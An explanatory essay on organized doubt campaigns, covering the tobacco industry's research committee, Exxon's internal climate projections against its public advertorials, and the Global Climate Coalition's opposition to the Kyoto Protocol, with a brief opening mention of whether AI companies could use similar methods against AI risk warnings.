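# Organized climate doubt by industry and think tanks, and whether AI risk warnings could meet the same

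## What manufactured doubt is, and the tobacco campaign that came first

From 1989 onward, fossil fuel companies, trade associations and conservative think tanks in the United States paid for campaigns that presented climate science as too uncertain to act on. They were part of a network known as the climate countermovement, made up of companies, associations, think tanks, foundations and advocates that opposed mandatory cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Cigarette manufacturers had developed most of the network's methods from 1953 onward. Since 2018, researchers have asked, in a smaller literature, whether AI companies could use the same methods against warnings that advanced AI might cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

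Manufactured doubt is an organized, interested effort to make a finding look less certain than its sponsors have reason to think it is. The definition has to leave a good deal out. Science needs people who dispute findings, and companies and political movements have every right to argue for what they want. Four tests mark the boundary:

1. Money: the sponsor stands to lose money if people accept the finding.
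2. Knowledge: the sponsor has evidence, often from its own staff, that the finding is probably right.
3. Concealment: the sponsor hides or understates its part in the message.
4. Fixed claims: the public claims stay the same while the evidence changes.

Honest scientific dissent does not meet the money test. In the 1930s and 1940s some physicians attributed the rise in lung cancer to better diagnosis, car exhaust or asphalt, and a physician could hold that view on the evidence, with no company paying for it. Open lobbying does not meet the concealment test, because when a cigarette maker sends its own vice president to Congress to argue against a tobacco tax, everyone in the room knows who is paying. Sincere ideological disagreement does not meet the knowledge test. A libertarian foundation may fund attacks on emissions rules because its officers distrust government and believe the science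 is weak, and they may be wrong without deceiving anyone. The physicist Richard Muller does not meet the fixed-claims test, because he changed his conclusion to fit the data even though one of his funders had an interest in the result. He doubted the global temperature record and studied it partly with money from a foundation of the Koch family, whose fortune comes largely from oil refining. He announced in 2011 that the warming was real and in 2012 that humans had caused almost all of it.

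Money and knowledge are part of the definition of manufactured doubt, while concealment and fixed claims are outward signs of it. The signs matter because proof of knowledge is usually in company files, which outsiders tend to see decades late, after a lawsuit or a leak. Tobacco is the best-documented case because litigation in the 1990s put tens of millions of pages of internal documents online.

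### The tobacco campaign

Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900 and more than 3,000 in 1950. Lung cancer, almost unknown as a cause of death in 1900, killed an estimated 4,000 people in 1935 and nearly three times as many a decade later. These figures come from *Written Direct*, historian of medicine Allan Brandt's testimony for the US government in its lawsuit against the tobacco industry. By 1953, *Time* and *Reader's Digest* had reported on research connecting the two trends, and cigarette sales and tobacco share prices had fallen. The companies' scientists were reading the same research. In February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the clinical, chemical and statistical evidence and reported a growing suspicion among cancer researchers, "or even acceptance", that the parallel rise was more than coincidence.

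On December 14, 1953, the heads of every major cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with executives of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, had called the meeting, the group's first since 1939, when a price-fixing conviction made such gatherings dangerous. The tobacco executives had planned a public information committee that would tell smokers the harms were unproven. John Hill, the head of the firm, thought mere denial would look self-interested, so he proposed that the industry sponsor research instead and put the word "research" in the committee's name. His firm also told the companies to stop hinting that one brand was safer than another, because this implied that cigarettes could be dangerous. The day after the meeting, Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, wrote that cancer research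 could be only half the answer and that the other half was public relations, which he described as "basically a selling tool". He also foresaw the problem of what to do with research results that went against the industry. On December 28, the chief executives approved the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

A week later the companies ran a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) acknowledged that doctors of professional standing had done the experiments linking cigarettes to cancer in mice. But it said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed on the cause, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". The companies promised money for research, a scientific director of national repute and an advisory board of scientists with no interest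 in the cigarette business.

The advertisement named its sponsors and their presidents at the foot of the page, but the committee concealed how closely the industry was involved in its work. Hill and Knowlton executives and industry scientists picked the scientific director. The executive director, W.T. Hoyt, had come from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific training. The first chairman, Hartnett, had just retired from Brown & Williamson. A panel of industry lawyers oversaw the work with lawsuits in mind. The committee's offices were one floor below Hill and Knowlton's in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The committee paid for real science, but on Brandt's reading most of it concerned the basic mechanisms of cancer and had little to do with whether cigarettes caused it. Meanwhile, its staff attacked the studies that addressed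 that question directly.

The slogan for manufactured doubt comes from a 1969 proposal inside Brown & Williamson, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces in part. The proposal recommended printing text about smoking and health beside the pictures in cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product", its writer explained, "since it is the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind. The line is weaker as a confession than people who quote it usually suggest, because the writer, whose identity is uncertain, went on to say that a public controversy would give the company a chance to put across "the real facts". A companion document called the link with lung cancer a "false conviction". Whoever drafted these papers either believed the company's position or kept up the pretence in private. The papers are good evidence of a strategy, but Teague's review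 and the later laboratory work are better evidence of what the companies knew.

In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, described the industry's approach more frankly in a memo that *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge* reproduces. He praised it as brilliantly conceived but called it a "holding strategy", one of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought it was failing with the public and would eventually fail with judges and juries too.

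He was right about the judges, though it took another 34 years. The Justice Department sued the companies in 1999 under the federal racketeering statute, and Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006 after a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of her ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), and its account of the evidence covers all four tests. The manufacturers feared for their sales and acted together to protect them. From the 1950s on, they acknowledged internally that smoking caused disease, more firmly as their own research accumulated. They set up a Center for Indoor Air Research to fund work on secondhand smoke "with the appearance of independence". And for more than forty years they kept to their 1954 position that the question was still open. That last fact is the most telling, because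 a cautious person could still have called the case unproven in January 1954, but nobody who had read the companies' files could have done so by the 1990s. Liggett, which had skipped the Plaza meeting but later joined the others, eventually admitted that smoking causes cancer, and Kessler treated the admission as part of its withdrawal from the conspiracy.

In its petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that the companies' statements were opinions in an ongoing scientific dispute, that nobody had shown any individual at the companies saying something he or she believed to be false, and that the law protects much of this speech as lobbying. The Court declined to hear the case, but the second argument raises a real problem for the knowledge test, here and in every later case. A company can hold a damning report in one department while a spokesman in another, who has never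 seen it, says what he sincerely thinks. It is therefore safer to apply the test to the organization and its decision-makers than to the individual speaker.

The tobacco campaign may not have been first in every respect. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* traces many of the same methods to the Sugar Research Foundation of the 1940s and argues that they then passed to the cigarette makers. The tobacco campaign was larger, and it left records that a court examined in full.

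### Why delay is enough

The tobacco industry had no evidence to disprove the link between smoking and cancer. It would have needed large studies showing that smokers fell ill no more often than other people, or another cause that fitted the numbers as well. But it could keep the question open with some credentialed people willing to point at the gaps that always exist in such research. Researchers cannot deliberately expose people to a suspected poison, so they study exposures that have already happened and extrapolate from animals. The epidemiologist David Michaels writes in Project Syndicate that absolute certainty is rarely possible in public health, so no one can meet a demand for it.

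A regulator also has to reach a decision and defend it, while a manufacturer with a product already on sale gains from every month without one. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris designed what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy against the US Environmental Protection Agency's risk assessment of secondhand smoke. A friendly congressman, Thomas Bliley, helped carry it out, and the assessment came two and a half years late, in December 1992, without anyone having to win the scientific argument. Delay also helped the companies after the verdict. Kessler ordered them in 2006 to publish corrective statements, but appeals held back the newspaper and television versions until 2017, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

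The European Environment Agency points out that sponsoring, publishing and criticizing research are all expensive, so corporate interests are more likely than public health groups to mount campaigns to manufacture doubt. A tobacco company could afford to run one for decades because the sales it was protecting were worth far more than the campaign cost.

### Climate science, the IPCC and the partisan gap

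The physics behind global warming was already old by 1988. John Tyndall showed in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much a change in its concentration would change the Earth's temperature. Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, when the air held about 315 parts per million of the gas. Thirty years later it held about 350. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 percent confident that the warming already under way was not a natural fluctuation. Many colleagues thought he had spoken too soon. They agreed that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but not on how much, how fast, or whether the warming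 was visible yet in the temperature record. In 1989 a scientist could still reasonably doubt that it was visible, though that doubt became steadily harder to defend.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports to governments on the state of climate research. Two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988. Volunteer scientists write its assessment reports by reviewing published research, and the panel does no research of its own. The first report appeared in 1990. Government delegates go through each report's summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists present. Oil-exporting states take part in this process, so the summaries tend to be cautious. In 1990 the panel said the observed warming might still be natural variability, and in 1995 it found "a discernible human influence on global climate".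 The governments' role in the summaries also lets opponents call the panel political.

A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a survey question. If 80 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans say that human activity causes global warming, the gap is 35 points. The size of the gap does not show who or what caused it. A gap can grow because only one party's views change, or because voters switch parties without changing their minds about the climate.

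### The standard account and its critics

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is the book that connected the tobacco and climate stories. It follows a small group of eminent American physicists, chiefly Frederick Seitz, Fred Singer, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, through disputes over tobacco smoke, missile defense, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Oreskes and Conway argue that the same few people, working with think tanks and industry, used the tobacco strategy each time, insisting that the science was unsettled and that regulation should therefore wait. The sociologist Robert Brulle, who traced the funding of the climate countermovement, told Breslow much the same in *Robert Brulle* (2012). He said the countermovement borrowed tactics tested in the tobacco fight and involved some of the same people and organizations.

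Critics mainly object that *Merchants of Doubt* underrates sincere belief. Someone who spreads doubt on the tobacco model knows that the doubt is unfounded. But someone who has spent a career fighting communism, and who sees every environmental rule as a step toward a planned economy, can convince himself that the science behind the rule is bad. Oreskes and Conway concede much of this, since they explain the physicists' conduct more by free-market conviction than by fees. The remaining dispute is whether the tobacco comparison still fits when the motive is conviction.

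Brulle's own findings partly support the critics. He described the countermovement's leading identifiable funders as conservative foundations that wanted minimal government intervention in the economy, and he estimated that ExxonMobil's share of the traceable money peaked at about 4 percent. Anonymous donations make any such share uncertain. A foundation whose officers truly disbelieved the science does not meet the knowledge test, no matter how much it spent or how long a delay it helped cause. An oil company cannot use that excuse if its own scientists had told it that the planet would warm.

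## What oil companies knew about warming, and what they said in public

Oil companies heard about the greenhouse effect from outsiders well before they studied it themselves. The American Petroleum Institute, the largest trade association of the US oil and gas industry, commissioned research on carbon dioxide at the California Institute of Technology in 1955, as Supran and Oreskes note in an addendum to *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). Four years later, at a New York symposium for the industry's centenary, the physicist Edward Teller warned the Petroleum Institute that carbon dioxide from burning fuel would warm the planet and could melt enough ice to flood coastal cities. In 1968 Stanford Research Institute researchers hired by the Petroleum Institute reported that carbon dioxide was building up and would probably raise temperatures by 2000.

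These warnings exposed the industry to the idea, but they do not meet the knowledge test. Teller was a guest speaker giving one physicist's view, and the global temperature had fallen slightly since the 1940s. An oil executive who remained unconvinced in 1959 shared that doubt with many scientists. Exxon's position was different twenty years later because the warnings came from its own staff.

### Exxon's research, and what its rivals knew

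In July 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. He showed a graph from a climate scientist's recent article that projected a "super-interglacial" hotter than any period in at least 150,000 years. Exxon then paid for joint research with Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty laboratory until the mid-1980s. Staff who reviewed the subject in 1979 wrote that, according to the most widely held theory, the present trend in fuel use would "cause dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", but added that the climate models of the day were very uncertain.

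The fullest statement is a 1982 briefing that Exxon marked as proprietary and circulated widely among its managers. It was a fair summary of the science at the time. The briefing estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1 degrees Celsius, a little below the Charney panel's range. It warned that if the Antarctic ice sheet melted, the sea could rise by about five meters and flood much of the US East Coast, and it said that limiting the greenhouse effect would take major cuts in fossil fuel burning. It also said that nobody yet had unambiguous evidence of warming or was likely to detect it before 1995.

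Mobil, a separate company until it merged with Exxon in 1999, had similar information. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) quotes a 1983 Mobil status report that put the warming from doubled carbon dioxide at roughly 1.7 to 3.3 degrees. Its writers stressed the uncertainty, but they also foresaw that public alarm could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. A Shell working group warned in a confidential 1988 report that by the time the warming was detectable, it might be too late for effective countermeasures.

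By the end of the 1980s, three of the largest oil companies had papers on file describing a probable warming of uncertain size, not yet clearly visible in the temperature record. University scientists were saying much the same in scientific journals, but the companies also had advice from people they employed and had reason to trust.

### Testing Exxon's projections against the thermometer

Several of the Exxon papers contain graphs of future temperature, and enough time has passed to check them. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published in *Science* in 2023. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists for any that projected both carbon dioxide and the resulting temperature. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed publications from 1985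 to 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic co-authors, and copied the other four from outside work.

Supran and colleagues compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication date to 2019, or to its last projected year if that came sooner. They did this in two ways. The simpler measure is warming per decade. Its weakness is that a modeler can get the physics right and still miss, because he guessed wrongly how much fuel people would burn. The other measure corrects for this by dividing the warming by the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra heat the atmosphere traps, in watts per square meter:

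implied warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square meter, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Where a document gave only concentrations, the change in forcing was calculated as 5.35 × ln(later CO₂ ÷ starting CO₂), the standard formula. If a model projects 0.9 degrees of warming while forcing rises by 1.85 watts per square meter, the implied warming is 1.8 degrees per doubling, whatever its emissions scenario.

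A projection counted as accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between it and the observations included zero. On warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections (63 percent) were accurate. Of the other six, four predicted too little warming and two too much. Some graphs included high, middle and low scenarios, and if each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 (83 percent) were accurate. On the forcing measure, 75 percent were accurate by either count. The published range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these four results.

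This kind of pass-or-fail test favors vague forecasts, since a projection with wide error bars is hard to contradict. It can also fail accurate ones, such as the graph in the 1982 briefing, which narrowly failed although it tracked the observed warming closely. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with the errors from predicting no change. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than predicting no change scores below zero. The 16 projections averaged 67 percent on both measures, and the company's own models averaged 72 and 75 percent. The 1982 graph scored 82 percent on warming per decade. On the same measure, the projections James Hansen took to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. The earliest Exxon projection, from 1977, greatly overestimated warming and did worse than predicting none.

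The projections Exxon's scientists reported averaged 0.20 degrees of warming per decade, give or take 0.04. Eighteen academic and government models from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19. Two of those 18 are also among the 16 that Exxon's scientists reported, but leaving them out barely changes the comparison.

Forecasters can turn out to be right even if they had good reason to doubt their forecasts, and nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known that the graph would score 82 percent in 2019. The uncertainty the scientists reported at the time is therefore more useful for the knowledge test than their accuracy in hindsight. Their projections carried an uncertainty of about 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for the independent models, and none of them allowed for zero human-caused warming. Eleven company documents from 1979 to 1985 also estimated when the human effect would become detectable, with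 a median estimate of the year 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced a discernible influence in 1995.

The company's chief executives described the science quite differently. In 1999 Lee Raymond said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from that at 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon's 1982 graph showed a temperature difference of 1.3 degrees between those two concentrations.

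### Comparing private and public statements

A few quotations from two executives could be unrepresentative. ExxonMobil made a similar complaint in 2015, when journalists first published the Exxon memos, calling the selection cherry-picked and inviting the public to read everything. Supran and Oreskes accepted the invitation for their 2017 study and coded 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications such as speeches and industry reports, and 36 advertorials from the *New York Times*. An advertorial is a paid newspaper advertisement written as an opinion article. Mobil had bought space for them on the paper's opinion page since the 1970s, and ExxonMobil continued to do so after the merger.

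They asked whether each document acknowledged or doubted that warming was real and human-caused, that it was serious, and that it was solvable. On the first question, a document could acknowledge, doubt, do both or take no position. One of the two researchers coded every document. Both then separately coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position of 89 percent of them. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85.

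Supran and Oreskes judged documents from four decades by the standards of the time each was written. They excused doubt that warming was real in documents up to 1990, and doubt that humans were causing it in documents up to 1995, because those were the years in which the IPCC reached its conclusion on each point. By that rule, 16 of the 20 internal papers that took a position (80 percent) acknowledged human-caused warming, as did 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers that did. Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 3 (12 percent) acknowledged it and 21 (81 percent) doubted it.

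The gap in acknowledgment is therefore about 68 percentage points. That number depends heavily on the rule about early doubts, however, because Exxon's staff wrote almost all of the internal papers before the first IPCC report, and most of them hedged. The published counts allow the sum to be done in other ways:

| What is compared | Internal papers | Advertorials | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
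| Plain acknowledgment, early doubts excused | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 68 |
| Plain acknowledgment, no doubts excused | 3 of 18 (17%) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 5 |
| Acknowledgment at least in part, no doubts excused | 14 of 18 (78%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 59 |

The small figure in the second row does not invalidate the study. Without the rule, 11 of the 18 internal papers move into the mixed category, because their writers said both that warming was likely and that much remained uncertain. The advertorials mostly left out the likelihood of warming. The third row measures this difference without relying on anyone's judgment about which doubts were reasonable, so its 59 points is the figure to trust.

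The hedged internal papers come mainly from before 1990, when hedging was justified, while the one-sided advertorials come from later years. In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate emission limits in Kyoto, nine advertorials expressed doubt. One said scientists still did not know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play in warming. Two years earlier, Mobil had helped write an industry coalition's internal primer, which rejected the contrarian theories then in circulation. Haroon Kheshgi, the company's principal climate scientist, contributed to the IPCC chapter that found a discernible human influence on climate.

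It is harder to say how much of this was intentional. The percentages describe documents, but don't show who approved an advertorial or whether that person had read the 1982 briefing. A communications department that consults only economists could produce the same gap without anyone lying. At least one internal paper from 2002 criticizes the IPCC for playing down uncertainty, so somebody inside the company privately held something like its public view. The company also did not keep its research secret. Its scientists published in journals, although Supran and Oreskes estimate that such papers had tens or hundreds of readers while the advertorials could reach millions.

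Individual documents are better evidence of intent. A 1988 Exxon memo on public affairs set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Somebody who thought the uncertainty was large could have written that in good faith in 1988. "Unsettled Science", an ExxonMobil advertorial from 2000, is much harder to read that way. It printed a graph from the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin's reconstruction of surface temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, one patch of the North Atlantic. Keigwin called the use of his data "very misleading" and said the results had no bearing on whether humans were warming the planet.

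Together, the papers meet the knowledge test if it applies to the organization, as it should. Exxon's own scientists had repeatedly told management in writing that the warming was probably coming. The concealment test is harder to meet because the advertorials carried the company's name.

### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil responded within days of the 2017 study. *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Oreskes and Supran, 2017) reports that the company pointed to a few sentences in two advertorials that acknowledged the risk, accused Oreskes and Supran of acting for money, and said they had withdrawn an allegation that it hid its research. They replied that both advertorials were already in their sample and that they had never made the allegation. ExxonMobil also said its researchers had "mirrored global understanding" of a developing science. Oreskes and Supran agree with that for every category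 of document except the advertorials.

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, formally criticized the study in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). He objected that it covered less than 3 percent of the advertorials in the *New York Times* and did not clearly distinguish Exxon from Mobil. The first objection is weak because most of the advertorials were about other subjects. Supran and Oreskes estimated that 4 percent or less took any position on warming.

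The second criticism is strong. The internal papers came overwhelmingly from Exxon, while 25 of the 36 advertorials, by the Daily Caller News Foundation's count, were published by Mobil before the two companies merged. The famous gap is therefore largely between what Exxon knew and what Mobil said, and a disagreement between two companies does not necessarily mean that either deceived anyone.

Supran and Oreskes answered in their 2020 addendum with a wider search that produced 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72 percent expressed doubt and 21 percent acknowledged human-caused warming. The larger sample narrows the 59-point gap to 52 points, but it also let them examine the merged company alone. Between 2000 and 2004, when ExxonMobil employed Exxon's climate scientists and had inherited its files, 12 of the 16 advertorials in which it took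 a position expressed doubt. In 2004, its scientists were publishing on how to stabilize atmospheric carbon dioxide, while an advertorial dwelt on the "debate over climate change". This answers the objection for the years after 1999. For earlier years, the case against Mobil rests on its 1983 report and its 1990s grants to Lamont-Doherty, a thinner record than Exxon's.

The sharpest attack on the coding came from Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, an authority on content analysis whose work the 2017 study cites. ExxonMobil paid her to evaluate the study for its defense against lawsuits that rely on these documents. Legal Newsline reported that she listed seven flaws. The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign* quotes her conclusion that the study "lacks reliability, validity, objectivity, generalizability, and replicability". According to InsideSources,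 she objected that the documents were neither a complete set nor a random sample. She also objected that Supran and Oreskes did the coding themselves, although Oreskes had tweeted two years earlier that of course Exxon had deliberately misled the public.

In reply, Supran and Oreskes stressed that ExxonMobil had hired Neuendorf, that Swarup had cited her without disclosing the payment, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published her report. These facts are relevant, but they don't make her wrong. Supran and Oreskes also have interests of their own, since the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study and both have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. The sampling complaint has some merit, because outsiders can study only the papers that have been released, and the ones journalists chose to publish may be unusually damaging. ExxonMobil could settle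 this point by opening the rest of its files.

The coders knew the hypothesis and could see which documents were advertisements, so they may well have leaned toward the answer they expected. People outside the dispute should have done the coding. Supran and Oreskes partly addressed this problem in 2021 in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, where they used software to compare the wording of 180 company documents and again found that the public texts stressed some subjects and avoided others. Bias in the original coding would also have to be very large to explain the result. A new coder would have to reverse about 15 of the 21 verdicts of doubt for the advertorials to acknowledge warming, even in part, as often as the internal papers did. The quotations behind every verdict are public, and according to Supran and Oreskes, Swarup did not challenge any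 of them.

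## The Global Climate Coalition and the fight over Kyoto, 1989 to 2002

The Global Climate Coalition, whose primer Mobil helped to write in 1995, was the first and largest American business coalition formed to oppose mandatory cuts in emissions. It began in June 1989 inside the National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby for US industrial companies, which housed and financially supported it until 1994. Sixteen companies and trade associations met once a month. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle 2022) traces their alarm to James Hansen's Senate testimony a year earlier and to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that had forced chemical companies to cut back substances that destroy the ozone layer. The founders wanted to prevent similar limits on carbon dioxide.

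*The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a report by the watchdog group Climate Investigations Center based on court papers, tax filings and private archives, lists the coalition's founders. They included the oil companies Shell, Texaco, Amoco, ARCO and Phillips Petroleum, the coal producer Peabody, and the electric utilities Southern Company and American Electric Power. The main trade associations for oil, coal and electricity also joined. Tom Lambrix of Phillips was the first chairman. Membership peaked at 79 in June 1991.

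The Global Climate Coalition's membership lists show that coal and electricity were at least as important in it as oil, though people often remember it as an oil lobby. In Brulle's count, utilities made up about 22 percent of the members on average, and coal companies, together with the steelmakers and railroads that depended on coal, about the same. Oil and gas accounted for 15 percent, and chemicals and transportation for 12 percent each. The Climate Investigations Center puts coal, oil, gas and utility interests at 57 percent over seven years of data. The two counts define the sectors differently, but in both, the fossil fuel industries and their largest customers form a majority. The Center also says that coal, oil and gas interests dominated the board, but Brulle writes that nobody knows how power was distributed inside the coalition.

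In October 1991 the coalition became a separate organization, because only recognized nonprofits could take part in the UN's environmental conference in Rio de Janeiro the following year. Its new executive director, John Shlaes, came from the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association. William O'Keefe of the American Petroleum Institute chaired its operating committee from 1994 and later took over from Shlaes. Members' dues funded the coalition entirely. Its tax records show that it spent $8.3 million in total, with a peak of just over $2 million in 1997.

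### The 1991 test campaign

While Shlaes was still at the Edison Electric Institute, the institute, the National Coal Association and the Western Fuels Association, a coal-buying cooperative of utilities, funded the Information Council on the Environment and gave it an advertising budget of $500,000 (Bily, 2024, *Information Council on the Environment (ICE)*). Its stated aim was to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Climate Files' *1991 Information Council for the Environment Test Denial Campaign Plan and Survey* describes the proposed campaign as a trial that could be a model for a national effort.

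The council ran the trial in Fargo, North Dakota; Flagstaff, Arizona; and Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its planning papers, which reached the press that summer, listed older, less educated men and younger, low-income women as target audiences. In one spot, the radio host Rush Limbaugh wrongly told listeners that Minneapolis had gotten colder. One of the newspaper advertisements, Informed Citizens for the Environment's *Who told you the earth was warming?* (1991), compared the warnings to Chicken Little's panic about the falling sky. It called proof of carbon dioxide's role "non-existent" and the underlying physics "still wide open to debate".

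The first claim was defensible in 1991, because the IPCC had said a year earlier that the warming might be natural. The second was false, because scientists had long established that carbon dioxide traps heat. The campaign also meets the concealment test. Its planners intended to test different names for the sponsor, and the name in this advertisement suggested a group of concerned neighbors. That made the named sponsor a front group, an organization that presents itself as independent while a hidden or understated sponsor funds or directs it.

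Western Fuels ended the campaign after six months. In an article republished by Global Policy Forum, Ivan Brandon, the public relations executive in charge, explained that the advertisements had been "more of a sledgehammer than a subtle effect". He and his clients decided to concentrate on what "our contrarian scientists" were saying. A contrarian scientist is a credentialed scientist who publicly disputes the main findings of climate science, whatever the motive. Western Fuels then funded a newsletter edited by one such scientist, the climatologist Patrick Michaels, and spent $250,000 on *The Greening of Planet Earth*, a video that promised bigger harvests from extra carbon dioxide. The Global Climate Coalition sent the video to more than 1,000 journalists and handed it out in Rio.

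### How the coalition worked

By September 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments it would repeat to Congress for the next decade: the science was uncertain, mandatory cuts would hurt the economy, and any agreement had to include developing countries. Brulle sorts the work behind those arguments into contesting the science, commissioning economic studies, public relations and lobbying.

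Employees of oil companies and coal-burning utilities ran the coalition's Science and Technology Assessment Committee, which handled its scientific work. In the mid-1990s about 30 percent of the coalition's spending on committees went to following the IPCC. In 1996 two Exxon employees briefed the committee on climate and disease, and one recommended finding "scientific leaders with 'diverse' views" and criticizing the predictive models. The committee then searched for a spokesman with "a medical degree and some reputation". It apparently found no one, and its co-chairman Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist, suggested approaching two think tanks that Mobil's foundation already supported. One of them, the American Council on Science and Health, won the contract for a paper, and the coalition obtained editorial discretion over the final text. In 1997 the council published a report on climate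 and health that named no corporate sponsor and defended fossil fuels as essential to human well-being. The Climate Investigations Center matched this report to the commissioned paper by subject and description but didn't find the paper's final text in the coalition's files. If they are the same document, the coalition paid for a supposedly independent health report and readers had no way to know it.

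The coalition released its first economic study in July 1989, three weeks after announcing its existence. The study estimated that a proposal then before Congress to cut carbon emissions by 20 percent by 2000 would raise power costs by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. In 1998 a study the coalition commissioned from the forecasting firm WEFA estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost a family of four $2,700. That summer a trade newspaper cited another coalition study to warn of losses of up to $120 billion, while the White House estimated $7 billion to $12 billion.

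Cost estimates are a legitimate part of a policy debate, but these gave readers the price of a climate treaty without the damage it might prevent. Paul Bernstein, one of the main economists behind the studies, later said that he and his colleagues had deliberately not fully examined the costs of failing to act. This omission served the same purpose as manufactured doubt, though it wasn't manufactured doubt in the strict sense because nobody was disputing a scientific finding. It was also harder to rebut, because a forecast of economic costs can't be checked until years later, and then only if the policy goes ahead.

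The coalition hired E. Bruce Harrison's public relations firm in 1993. Harrison had worked on the chemical industry's attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. For 1995, his firm planned to recruit business leaders in particular congressional districts to speak for the coalition and to try to get them into local news. It also planned to find an economist to make the case nationally as an outside expert. By 1997 the coalition was giving its members a list of "grassroots" allies in the states. Eight of the contacts worked for a drivers' group that the carmakers' trade association had set up, and three belonged to the Texas branch of a political group founded by Charles and David Koch. This comes close to astroturf, which is paid activity made to look like spontaneous public support, although some of the people on the list no doubt believed what they were saying.

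The coalition lobbied at every major round of UN talks. In Rio it opposed binding limits, and the treaty signed there, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, contained none. But the US government had needed little persuading. The historian of technology Paul Edwards and the climatologist Stephen Schneider point out in *The 1995 IPCC Report* (1997) that US governments since Reagan's had accepted only voluntary targets. The coalition sent 25 people to the next big meeting, in Berlin in 1995, but governments agreed to negotiate binding limits anyway. A year later, in Geneva, 28 delegates registered under the coalition's name, and another 17 employees of member companies wore the badges of eight other organizations. The Climate Investigations Center treats the extra badges as a disguise. That may be right, but big companies belong to many associations, and wearing a badge from one of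 them doesn't prove an intention to hide membership in another.

The coalition's main success in Washington before Kyoto came in October 1993, when the Clinton administration published a climate plan that relied entirely on voluntary measures. The coalition told the manufacturers' association that it had "played a pivotal role". Its member companies gave $63 million to members of Congress between 1989 and 1999, but they were large and had many other interests there, so the total is weak evidence of their efforts to influence climate policy.

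### The primer of 1995

In December 1995, as the IPCC was completing its second report, the science committee was working on a background paper called "Predicting Future Climate Change: A Primer". Bernstein wrote the draft, in which he told members that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions were "well established and cannot be denied", according to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*. He thought the rival explanations proposed by contrarian scientists raised interesting questions but offered no "convincing arguments against the conventional model", and he called the work of Michaels and the MIT meteorologist Richard Lindzen "not convincing".

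The committee cut the roughly five-page section on contrarian theories before the primer went public. The approved version described claims that humans had already significantly affected the climate as apparently "unsubstantiated". In the same month as the draft, the coalition cited Lindzen and Michaels in its bulletin and told readers that "no credible scientific evidence exists" that human activity had changed the climate.

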